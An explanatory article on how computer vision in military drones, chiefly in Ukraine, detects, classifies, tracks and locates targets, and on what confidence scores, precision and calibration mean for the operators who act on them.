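# Computer vision in military drones, from the operator's picture to automated action

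## Drone video, computer vision and the operator

Computer vision is software that extracts information from images. On a military drone, it finds objects in the camera's video, classifies each one as a type such as "tank" or "truck", and tracks them as they move. An operator sees the results as boxes and labels on a screen, or as symbols on a map. The results can also trigger a preset action, such as an alert, a turn of the camera or the final part of an attack. Much of the public evidence about how armies use this software comes from the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

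### Three kinds of drone

Reconnaissance drones in Ukraine provide two layers of imagery below the satellites, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the study. Fixed-wing aircraft film from high up, and small quadcopters, including the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, fly short missions close to the ground. One widely used model is the Vector, from the German firm Quantum Systems, which had more than 500 of them in Ukraine at the time of the study. A Vector finds a target and sends the target's position to a heavier drone or to artillery.

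A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its nose camera. Most carry an explosive and fly into the target, though crews refit the same frame as a bomber, a scout or a radio relay. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, out of about 2 million drones of all kinds.

Long-range strike drones fly hundreds of kilometres, mostly along a planned route, to reach targets deep inside the enemy country. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them into Russia almost daily (Michigan Public, 2026).

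Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck on a road a few kilometres behind the front. The truck may be carrying shells to a gun battery or a farmer's goods to market. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 400 metres of ground, each pixel spans about 20 centimetres, and an eight-metre truck is about 38 pixels long. If the operator zooms out until the picture covers two kilometres, the truck is only about eight pixels long.

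### The video link, and where the software runs

A radio link carries the drone's video to the operator and the operator's commands to the drone. Jamming sends radio noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal and the picture breaks up or the commands stop arriving. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, especially when the drone flies low, as an FPV drone does in the final seconds of an attack.

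Armies also jam satellite navigation. A drone may then still send good video, but anyone trying to put the truck on a map no longer has the drone's exact position. Computer vision offers a partial remedy. Software can compare the terrain and landmarks below with maps the crew loaded before the flight, as ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* explained in August 2026.

The recognition software can run on the ground or on the drone. With ground processing, the drone sends video over the link to a computer at a command post or data centre. That computer can be large, and many people can use its results, but it receives no new video once the link fails. With onboard processing, a small computer on the drone analyses the video directly, so jamming the link does not interrupt the analysis. This computer is less powerful, yet it must process live video at 30 or more frames a second,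 with millions of pixels in each frame. According to CSIS, the modules that Ukrainian firms fit to their drones are usually smaller than a bar of soap. Developers therefore give them small networks that look for a few kinds of object.

Even on the ground, computing is scarce. VEZHA, the live video service within Ukraine's battlefield information system Delta, uses software to prioritise feeds with a lot of activity over those showing empty fields. When its team analyses recordings afterwards, it reserves automated detection for high-altitude or low-resolution footage, because people can analyse clear footage from a low-flying Mavic themselves.

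An onboard system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law lets a drone finish an attack without its link to the pilot. In a test that a reporter watched for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a pilot flew an FPV drone without explosives towards an old car on a dirt road and selected the car on the monitor. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself, which is called target lock. The company's onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, where jamming would otherwise be most disruptive.

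### How a network learns to recognise a truck

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, with one number for the brightness of each pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations on those numbers. A great many adjustable values, called weights, set how much each number counts at each stage. In a convolutional network, a common type for image work, the early stages respond to edges and patches of colour. Later stages combine these into parts, such as a wheel or a cab, and then into whole objects. The network learns to recognise a truck through training, which sets the weights, rather than from a description written by a programmer.

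Training begins with images in which people have drawn a box around each object and entered its type. The network processes an image and produces boxes and types of its own. A formula turns the gap between the network's output and the human labels into a single number, the loss (L). The training program then calculates, for every weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

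w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The term ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection of images many times, until the loss stops falling. Given a new picture, the trained network returns a list of detections. Each detection is the software's report that an object of a certain kind is at a certain place in the image, with a confidence score from 0 to 1.

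The network can use only what is in the pixels and the labels. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS explained in a December 2024 Reuters report, republished by ThePrint, that models learn to recognise targets from shapes and colours, so the size of the collection and the quality of the images matter. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security added that people know intuitively what is or isn't a road or an ambush, while a machine needs training on each. Shape and colour may well be enough to tell the truck on the road from a tank, but they do not reveal what is under its tarpaulin.

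Ukraine's experience shows how closely a model depends on the footage used to train it. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later the Avengers team in the defence ministry, labelled video from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to spot Russian columns. The models became much less useful after the Russian army withdrew from the north and its vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. The team turned to drone video, where the angle, the resolution and the size of the objects keep changing. Volunteers and private companies were doing much of the labelling, so the team wrote common rules to keep it consistent.

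The team also built a validation dataset, a separate set of images used only to check the result of training. CSIS reports that for a particular Russian tank, such a set includes pictures of the tank in other paint colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. Without separate images, developers could not tell whether a network had learned what the tank looks like or had only memorised its training pictures.

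Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the Avengers collection held 5 million labelled frames by August 2026 and that domestic companies could train models on it. A drone developer for the National Guard with the call sign Jack told Euromaidan Press in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) that keeping so much footage in one place speeds up development. It also creates a target for spies, and a second developer, Walrus, warned that the images can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets.

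### Why armies automated the watching

The American military ran into the problem first. It had spent about 15 years buying drones with high-resolution cameras for Afghanistan and Iraq, and someone had to watch every hour of video. On 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), which founded Project Maven. The project's first job was to sort the video from surveillance drones (Breaking Defense, 2017).

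Maven was meant to relieve analysts of mundane tasks connected with watching video, which took 80 per cent of their time, according to Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the Pentagon's director for defense intelligence, in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). He said that an analyst who spotted something typically typed it into a spreadsheet by hand. Later that year he told an audience that analysts watched screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, "doing the same thing photographic interpreters were doing in World War II" (AIwire, 2017). The Maven team started with 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense. Maven was then a tool for analysts, and the military later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which puts detections and other intelligence on a shared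 map.

Ukraine has far more drone video to watch. Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said in 2025 that fixed-wing drones alone produced more than 50,000 video streams a month (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*). UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeated that figure in October 2026 and applied it to all unmanned systems at the front, but it was already out of date. In August, the ministry had said that its detection software was processing more than 100,000 drone streams a month.

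If each of those streams lasted an hour, about 570 people would have to watch for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, to see everything once. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, put the archive of combat footage that Ukraine has opened to its allies at more than two million hours, or 228 years, with over five terabytes added every day. The officers and engineers whom CSIS interviewed worried that people miss small objects in high-altitude footage when their concentration drops, and that manual review delays reports to those who can act on them.

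Jamming and a shortage of good pilots created pressure to automate attack drones. Flying an FPV drone by hand into a moving vehicle takes long practice. CSIS gives a success rate of around 10 to 20 per cent for manual attacks, and around 70 to 80 per cent where software flies the final approach. Training on the automated systems takes between 30 minutes and a day. These figures may be unreliable, since they rest largely on interviews, some of them with people who sell the systems. But a short-handed army would have reason to want the software even if the real gain were half as large.

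### How widely armies use it

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the drones the country built that year. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report carried by the Christian Science Monitor at the end of 2024, found dozens of Ukrainian systems in use on a small part of the fleet. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War published a review titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

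By August 2026, Ukrainian units were striking targets with more than 70 different systems that use AI and computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies made drones with such software, and Brave1 Market, the government's marketplace for military technology, offered 46 products. The ministry wants computer vision on every drone at the front. These figures do not show what share of the drones in the air can recognise anything, because they count products and companies, and the 46 products include optical stabilisation as well as target recognition.

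Russia also uses AI-enabled drones. In October 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported that the Russian defence ministry had opened its own combat data to developers. The UK government announced that Britain had signed an agreement in August for access to the Avengers data.

### From camera to action in eight steps

There are eight steps between the camera and any action. The table shows the truck example at each step, along with what a person can do at that point.

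| Step | What happens | The truck | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture | The camera records video | The truck enters the picture | Choose where the drone flies and looks |
| 2. Detect | Software marks an object in the image | A box appears around the truck | Notice what the software missed |
| 3. Classify | Software gives the object a type and a confidence score | "Truck, 0.83" | Correct the label |
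| 4. Track | Software follows the object from frame to frame as the same object | The box stays with the truck as it passes behind trees | Check that it is still the same truck |
| 5. Locate | Software works out a position on the ground | The truck gets map coordinates | Compare them with landmarks |
| 6. Display | The result appears on a screen or map | A symbol moves along the road | Interpret it, ask for a closer look |
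| 7. Trigger | A rule set in advance compares the detection with its conditions | The rule covers vehicles on this road | Write the rule beforehand, or require approval |
| 8. Action | The system carries out what the rule prescribes | An alert sounds, or an attack begins | Approve it, stop it or carry it out |

Real systems combine or omit some of these steps. Many networks detect and classify objects in a single calculation. A reconnaissance feed may end at step 6, with a symbol on a map and an officer who decides what to do. An attack drone that has lost its link does not need step 6, because no operator can see the output.

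A mistake at one step also carries through to the later ones. If the software labels a farm truck as a military vehicle at step 3, the symbol on the map will be wrong even if the tracking is perfect and the coordinates are exact. An officer who sees only the symbol is less likely to notice the mistake than an analyst who has the video open.

The handover is the point where a decision passes from a person to the machine, or back. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless they stop it. Both arrangements need either a working link at step 8 or a decision made before the link was lost.

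Official descriptions do not always make clear when a person makes that decision. ForUA reported that the Ukrainian defence ministry insists a person makes the final decision on choosing and striking a target. But the ministry's list of common uses for models trained on the Avengers data includes missions in which an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Both statements can be true if that logic includes a request for approval, or if the ministry counts the order to search the area as the final decision. In the second case, the person decides before the system has detected a target.

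## What a machine's label on the video means

On the operator's screen, a box around a truck with the words "Truck, 0.83" can look like an established fact. The label is the result of several calculations on a patch of pixels, and an officer can easily read more into it than those pixels support. The officer might also mistake 0.83 for the chance that the truck belongs to an army.

### From frame to labelled box

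Many drone detectors belong to a family of neural networks called YOLO ("you only look once"), which find and classify objects in a single calculation. *Computer Vision for UAV-based Reconnaissance under Conditions of Modern Warfare* (Kot, 2025) describes a system from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute that uses one. Its software picks frames from the video, prepares the images, runs the detector and discards weak results. It then combines the remaining detections over a short period and sends them to the operator.

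A detector first calculates the corners of a possible box, and a score for every class on its list, at many positions across the image. One frame can yield thousands of these candidates, nearly all on empty ground. The software deletes every candidate whose best score falls below a threshold. The people who set up the system choose that threshold, and they may require a higher score for an action than for showing a box on a screen.

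Several of the surviving boxes usually sit on the same truck. To find duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes overlap, using a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Two boxes of 50 by 25 pixels, one five pixels to the right of the other, share 1,125 pixels and together cover 1,375, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.82. The software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes any other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, often around 0.5. This removes most duplicates, but if two trucks stand close together and the camera films them at an angle, their boxes may overlap so much that only one truck keeps its label.

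The detector treats each frame as a new picture. When Project Maven's first algorithms reached American operators in Somalia in 2017, the labels flickered on and off because the software found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the analysts found the flickering distracting and quickly stopped using the software. They later helped work out whether the software should draw a box around an object or cover it with a blob, which could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

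A tracker reduces the flicker. It uses an object's recent movement to predict where the box should be in the next frame, then matches new detections to the prediction. If nothing matches, the tracker can carry the box forward for a moment, so the truck keeps its label while it passes behind trees. After a long gap, or on a crowded road, it may attach the old label to a different vehicle. Manson also described small drone boats whose software sometimes couldn't follow a ship because of ocean spray on the lens.

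To put the truck on a map, software combines the position of the box in the image with the drone's location, the direction of the camera and the height of the ground. The Maven team paired its algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The farther the truck is from the camera, the more a small error in the camera's angle shifts its symbol on the map. From a height of 1,000 metres, with the camera pointing halfway between straight down and the horizon, an error of one degree shifts the symbol by about 35 metres, which in a village could put the truck in the next street.

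### How altitude limits the label

For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

g = 2h × tan(α/2) ÷ N

where h is the drone's height, α is the camera's angle of view and N is the number of pixels across the picture. If the drone climbs to twice the height without zooming in, each pixel covers twice the width of ground. A vehicle then has half the length in pixels and a quarter of the area.

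| Ground covered by one pixel | Vehicle, 5 m by 2 m | Person seen from above, 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 100 by 40 pixels | 10 pixels wide |
| 10 cm | 50 by 20 pixels | 5 pixels wide |
| 20 cm | 25 by 10 pixels | 2 to 3 pixels wide |
| 40 cm | about 12 by 5 pixels | about 1 pixel wide |

At 10 centimetres per pixel, the vehicle still has a recognisable outline, but the person is a patch about five pixels wide, too small to show a uniform or an object in the hand. Many detectors also shrink the picture before analysing it. If a frame is reduced from 1,920 pixels across to 640, the person becomes less than two pixels wide. Kot changed the input size and other settings to suit the small objects in high-altitude footage.

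Small objects also do worse in tests because of how detections are scored. A detection commonly counts as correct only if its box and the box a person drew have an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose the software places each box one pixel too far to the right and one pixel too low. The IoU is still 0.87 for the 50-by-20-pixel vehicle, but it falls to 0.47 for a person who fills a 5-by-5-pixel square, so that detection counts as wrong.

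Better cameras and models have extended these limits. CSIS reports that the distance at which Ukrainian systems recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

### Four ways to read "truck"

An officer may take the label to mean that something is there, that it is a truck, that it is a military truck, or that the army may lawfully attack it. The video image supports some of these conclusions much more strongly than others.

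| Reading | What the pixels can show | What else an officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something is there | Usually enough, if the object is large enough and stands out from the ground | A second frame or another sensor in doubtful cases |
| It is a truck | Often enough, from its outline and proportions | Sufficient resolution, and a detector trained on similar vehicles |
| It is a military truck | Sometimes, if it carries a weapon or markings, or only armies use the model | Knowledge of who is using it and for what |
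| An attack would be lawful | Never enough on their own | Facts about the truck's use and the people nearby, and a legal judgement |

The score of 0.83 applies to the claim that the object is a truck. The network calculated it by comparing the object with the classes in its training data, and a farmer's truck and an army truck of the same model would get about the same score. If those classes don't include a tractor with a trailer, the software may well label one a truck, because it can only assign one of its classes or report nothing.

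Some class lists distinguish civilian trucks from military ones. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system described by CSIS, has separate classes for civilian automobiles, minivans and trucks alongside tanks, artillery and infantry. Other lists are easier to misread. Kot's training set for "military objects" contains 840 tanks, 910 trucks and 760 passenger cars. If software trained on it draws a box around a car, the box means only that the object looks like a car, but an officer who knew only that the software was for military reconnaissance might think it was a military vehicle.

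Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wrote in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that knowing an object is a tank or a truck is often enough for intelligence analysis, but that targeting requires finer distinctions. Telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, for example, has operational and legal consequences, according to Pierson. Labelled pictures for such distinctions are hard to get. In Ukraine, even the exact type does not show whose tank it is, because both armies use the T-72.

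Other sensors can add evidence about how people are using a vehicle. The X10D, a drone made by the American company Skydio, has a thermal camera that measures temperature, which helps an operator judge whether a vehicle was running recently or is abandoned. A warm engine shows that someone drove the vehicle, but not who they were or what they were carrying.

### Recall, precision and calibration

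Two measures describe how often a detector is right, and a developer can improve one at the expense of the other:

recall = right detections ÷ all real objects of interest

precision = right detections ÷ all detections

Missing a military vehicle lowers the software's recall, and marking a barn as one lowers its precision. A detector that marked every object in sight as a military vehicle would have perfect recall, but its labels would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish military vehicles from anything else.

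Precision also depends on how many military vehicles there are to find. In a hypothetical example, a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 50 are military vehicles. The software finds 70 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other objects as military vehicles.

| | Marked as military | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Other objects | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |

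The operator receives about 135 detections, and only 35 of them are right. Precision is 26 per cent, even though the software handled 99 per cent of the non-military objects correctly. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, as might happen near an assembly area, the same software would produce 1,400 right detections and 80 wrong ones, a precision of 95 per cent. A developer who tests on footage full of tanks can therefore report high precision that would not hold on a country road.

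Raising the threshold usually removes wrong detections along with some right ones. Suppose a stricter setting cut recall to 50 per cent and false alarms to 0.1 per cent. On the road with 50 military vehicles, the operator would then see 25 right detections and about 10 wrong ones, and the software would miss the other 25 military vehicles. The better setting depends on whether a person will check each box and how serious a miss would be.

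A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 83 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.83 should be right. Developers check calibration by grouping test detections by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that were right. Good calibration does not require high accuracy. A detector that is right only 30 per cent of the time would be well calibrated if its scores were around 0.3, and an operator could see from those scores that any given detection was probably wrong.

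Scores that are well calibrated in one place may not be in another. Suppose software labels an object "military vehicle, 0.83", and its scores were well calibrated on test images in which half of the objects were military vehicles. The score then corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1 that the label is right. On the illustrative road there are 199 other objects for each military vehicle, so if the objects look the same as they did in the test, the odds fall to 5 to 199, which is a chance of between 2 and 3 per cent.

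An officer cannot do this calculation without knowing what was in the test images and what is normally on the road. Pierson wrote that American intelligence and military organisations have little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. Without such doctrine, they tend to fall back on manual review.

### What recent tests measured

The best-known figures for a system in use come from its owner. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* (2025) that its Avengers platform can identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. UNITED24 Media still relied on those figures in October 2026.

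The 70 per cent appears to be recall. The ministry gave no false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate precision from its announcement. It also didn't say how many vehicles the test included, how high the drones flew or what the weather was like. Ukrainian developers sometimes publish false-alarm rates. For example, CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles.

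Software that finds 70 per cent of vehicles in each frame would be much better than software that finds 70 per cent over a whole video, because it can find in one frame a vehicle it missed in another. If misses were independent, software that missed a truck in 30 per cent of frames would miss it in ten consecutive frames about six times in a million. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the same tree or awkward angle can cause misses in many frames in a row.

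In 2.2 seconds, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 24 metres, which matters little for a symbol on a map. A person watching clear footage may be just as quick, but the software can process thousands of streams at once and does not tire.

Kot's study gives more detail about conditions, but all its results come from simulated images. Its main measure is mean average precision (mAP). Average precision summarises the precision for one class as the threshold falls and recall rises, and mAP is the average across all classes, with 1 as a perfect score. A box counted as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.5. Kot compared ordinary training with training on images to which the software had added smoke, flashes, blur, noise and changes in brightness.

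| Conditions | mAP, ordinary training | mAP, with added smoke, blur and other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, low altitude | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Daytime, high altitude | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Low light | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Smoke | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Training on altered images raised scores by 0.10 to 0.12 in every condition. Even so, the model trained on them scored no higher in smoke than the ordinary model did from high altitude on a clear day. Kot attributes the largest losses to high altitude and heavy smoke, but low light reduced these scores more than altitude did. The detector was most reliable on large objects with clear shapes and had the most trouble with small groups of people and with objects that blend into the terrain.

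The gain may be smaller with real smoke, since both the training effects and the test images were artificial. Kot also compared models of different sizes. The smallest scored 0.71 and processed 42 frames a second, while the largest scored 0.79 at 14 frames a second. Only the smallest could process every frame of video shot at 30 frames a second, so a developer who needs that speed onboard has to accept lower accuracy.

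### Two older results, traced back

One American test has become a standard example of a machine giving wrong answers with high confidence. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that had done well in perfect conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

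The algorithm "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, though "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90 percent may be its average confidence score or the share of its answers that received high scores. Either way, the algorithm was very poorly calibrated, which Simpson blamed on the training data.

Later accounts have made the test sound more like combat. Military Times wrote that the program scored about 25 per cent "in real conditions". Defense One described a narrower test, in which the sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles changed, and gave no sample size. The result is good evidence that a program can keep giving high confidence scores when its accuracy collapses. It does not give an error rate for the Air Force's recognition software in general, and certainly not for software in 2026.

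Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, according to York's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024). York credited these figures to Bloomberg, although the headline names The New York Times.

York's figures indicate that, around 2023, trained soldiers were better than Maven at recognising tanks and that snow roughly halved the software's success rate. The comparison is incomplete, because York gave no snow figure for the soldiers, who presumably also find white vehicles harder to see on white ground. The figures cover various kinds of imaging data, not only drone video, and don't show how often people or software saw a tank where there was none.

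Two even older figures show why the choice of measure matters. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, put Maven's accuracy at about 80 per cent a week after its combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reported that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the 80 per cent was recall. Out of 100 real objects, the software might have found 80 while putting another 90 boxes on rocks and bushes, giving it a precision of 47 per cent. Yet during one live raid, the same generation of software found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

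Later reports describe large differences in performance between places. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. Long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a search of an area 20 by 50 kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections. The American corps that used Maven to support Ukraine passed on 267 possible targets on its busiest day, so people or further checks must have removed many detections first.

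Most of the newer public figures concern speed. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, about 20 people using the system in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. This comparison shows a gain in productivity but does not measure what share of the yellow boxes on the users' screens was right, and analysts remain responsible for checking them.

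### Why accuracy drops in the field

Training does not ensure that a network will do well on pictures that look different from its training images. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point wrote that machine-learning algorithms recognise patterns reliably only in surroundings consistent with those of their training. Some of the patterns that distinguished tanks in the training pictures may belong to the background.

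Terrain was the problem in the Philippines, where the footage showed people in front of thick green jungle instead of the dusty yellow ground in the Afghan footage. In Afghanistan, Maven's software had at first identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. In Somalia, it had labelled clouds as flying school buses. No analyst would make that last mistake, which helps explain why an operator cannot judge a detector's weak points by imagining what would fool a person.

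Snow covers the edges of objects and changes their colours, fog lowers contrast, and darkness adds noise to the image. Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, claims that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light. It gives no figures for those conditions, and both Kot's simulations and the reported Maven result suggest that accuracy would be lower than in clear daylight. Infrared and radar can help where ordinary cameras fail, but they also have limits.

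Vehicles also change, as an army may fit new armour or nets, introduce a new model, or leave wrecks on the battlefield. Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Even when the software correctly labels a wreck as a "tank", the officer has no reason to attack it.

Camouflage mainly lowers recall, because the software misses hidden objects. Decoys lower precision, because the software labels them as real. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and imitation artillery, which have the shapes that the network was trained to find, so a high score for one of these means only that the imitation is good. CSIS states both that AI software counters decoys and that decoys confuse algorithms and human operators. The two statements are compatible if software recognises the decoys in its training data but fails on new ones, but CSIS offers no test results that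 show whether it does.

Putting the software on the drone adds practical problems. The Pentagon repurposed Maven algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from drones, and they sometimes succeeded in demonstrations. But Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. She blamed late deliveries, the difficulty of fitting the software to many different aircraft, and companies that preferred their own algorithms.

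### Retraining on combat footage

When accuracy drops, developers usually collect pictures from the new conditions, label them and retrain the network. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. Manson told Bateman that the American team gathered more satellite images, used the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv as training material and had the algorithms retrained overnight. The retrained algorithms began to find vehicles that the Americans could report to Ukraine.

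Overnight retraining is possible only when someone has already labelled the images. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At one minute per image, that is about 167 hours of work, or roughly a month for one person. The Maven team also had to narrow more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022.

Ukrainian developers retrain their models often as decoys and camouflage change. They have found that small models, each made for footage from a particular drone or for satellite images, are much more accurate than one model for everything. A small model also needs fewer training pictures, so a team can update it sooner. Where real pictures are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones or alter those they have, as Kot did with smoke. Defense One noted that the shortage is worse for armies than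 for makers of self-driving cars, because pedestrians are far easier to photograph from every angle than Russian or Chinese missiles.

Pierson wrote that negative examples, or pictures without a target, often matter as much as positive detections. To stop a detector from marking hay wagons as military trucks, its developers need plenty of pictures of hay wagons in the training set.

In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry launched Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies can train and test military models on data close to real conditions, UNITED24 Media reported. The Avengers collection comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors and includes tanks, artillery, infantry, air defence systems and Shahed attack drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026). Enabled Intelligence plans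 to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026).

Half a million hours is 57 years of video, but raw footage must be labelled before it becomes training data. The 5 million labelled frames in the Avengers collection would make about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Developers have good reason to label scattered frames, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Still, people may only ever examine a small fraction of an archive closely.

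Combat footage also has gaps that more hours of filming will not necessarily fill. Crews film the places where they expect the enemy, and labellers can mark only what they notice. If a vehicle is hidden so well that nobody sees it, the training data shows it as empty forest. If nobody discovers that a tank is an inflatable decoy, labellers mark it "tank", and the network learns to identify similar decoys as tanks. Reports from the ground after a strike can correct some of these labels, but only where someone was able to inspect the site.

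Each retrained model needs to be tested again, because training on new pictures can make it worse at something it used to do well. Pierson complained that approval procedures in the United States prevent rapid updates to models, and that security classification rules often keep developers from getting the pictures they need. Ukraine's faster cycle gets new models to the front while their training pictures are still current, but it leaves less time to measure how many false alarms the latest version produces.

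## What the operator sees and understands

An officer who reads "truck" on a screen still has to work out what the truck is doing on that road and where it will go next. Psychologists call this situational awareness, which consists of perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots, divided situational awareness into these three levels. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) uses the same levels (the co-author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica).

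| Level | The truck | How the officer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | A truck is driving north on the road | The officer is looking at another feed |
| 2. Understanding | It is taking grain from a farm to a mill | The officer takes the sacks for ammunition |
| 3. Projection | It will reach the village in about five minutes | The officer expects it to stay on the road, and it turns off |

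Detection and tracking help mainly with perception. Software can also make simple projections. For example, if the truck is three kilometres from the village and drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it will arrive in four and a half minutes. But this is true only if the driver is going to the village, and the officer has to understand the purpose of the trip to judge that.

A video feed is data whether or not anybody is watching, and a shared map is a record of what people and software have entered. Awareness is what one person knows at one moment, so two officers with the same map may have very different awareness of the same scene. One may have watched a truck driver unload sacks at a farm, while the other has just opened the map and knows only that it shows a truck symbol near some buildings.

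Some authors also apply the term "situational awareness" to machines. In *Solutions for Scalable Situational Awareness in Remote Autonomous Systems*, Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues use it for a system's own ability to perceive, understand and predict its surroundings. By that definition, a drone could have good situational awareness while its operator had none.

### VEZHA and the Delta map

In Ukraine, drone crews share their video through VEZHA, and observers put what they find on the Delta map. Andreasen (2026), in *Borrow What Works*, describes an operator with thirty live feeds on one dashboard. The operator chose them by unit and area from a larger pool. When the Avengers software detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed. A person then checks the video, classifies the object and publishes it to a layer of the map. Andreasen is a US Army helicopter instructor who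 spent six months with the American group that supports Ukraine.

The reviewer classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, according to Andreasen's account for the Modern War Institute. The entry might be "car", "howitzer" or "unknown". Reviewers who keep to this do not mark a farmer's truck on the map as a military truck. Each symbol has a record that can hold the image, time, location, earlier sightings and the name or handle of whoever reported the object. Another user can check the image or message that person.

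*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report, describes the screens in an underground command post. Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames marked objects that were hard to assign to either side. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the map for all nearby units. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air.

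Using colour to mark which side a vehicle belongs to is a stronger claim than naming its type, but the orange frames at least show the officer when there is some doubt.

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from the report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 13 kilometres from its reported position after 20 minutes, but at most about 3 after five. The shorter delay therefore helps to keep the officer's picture current.

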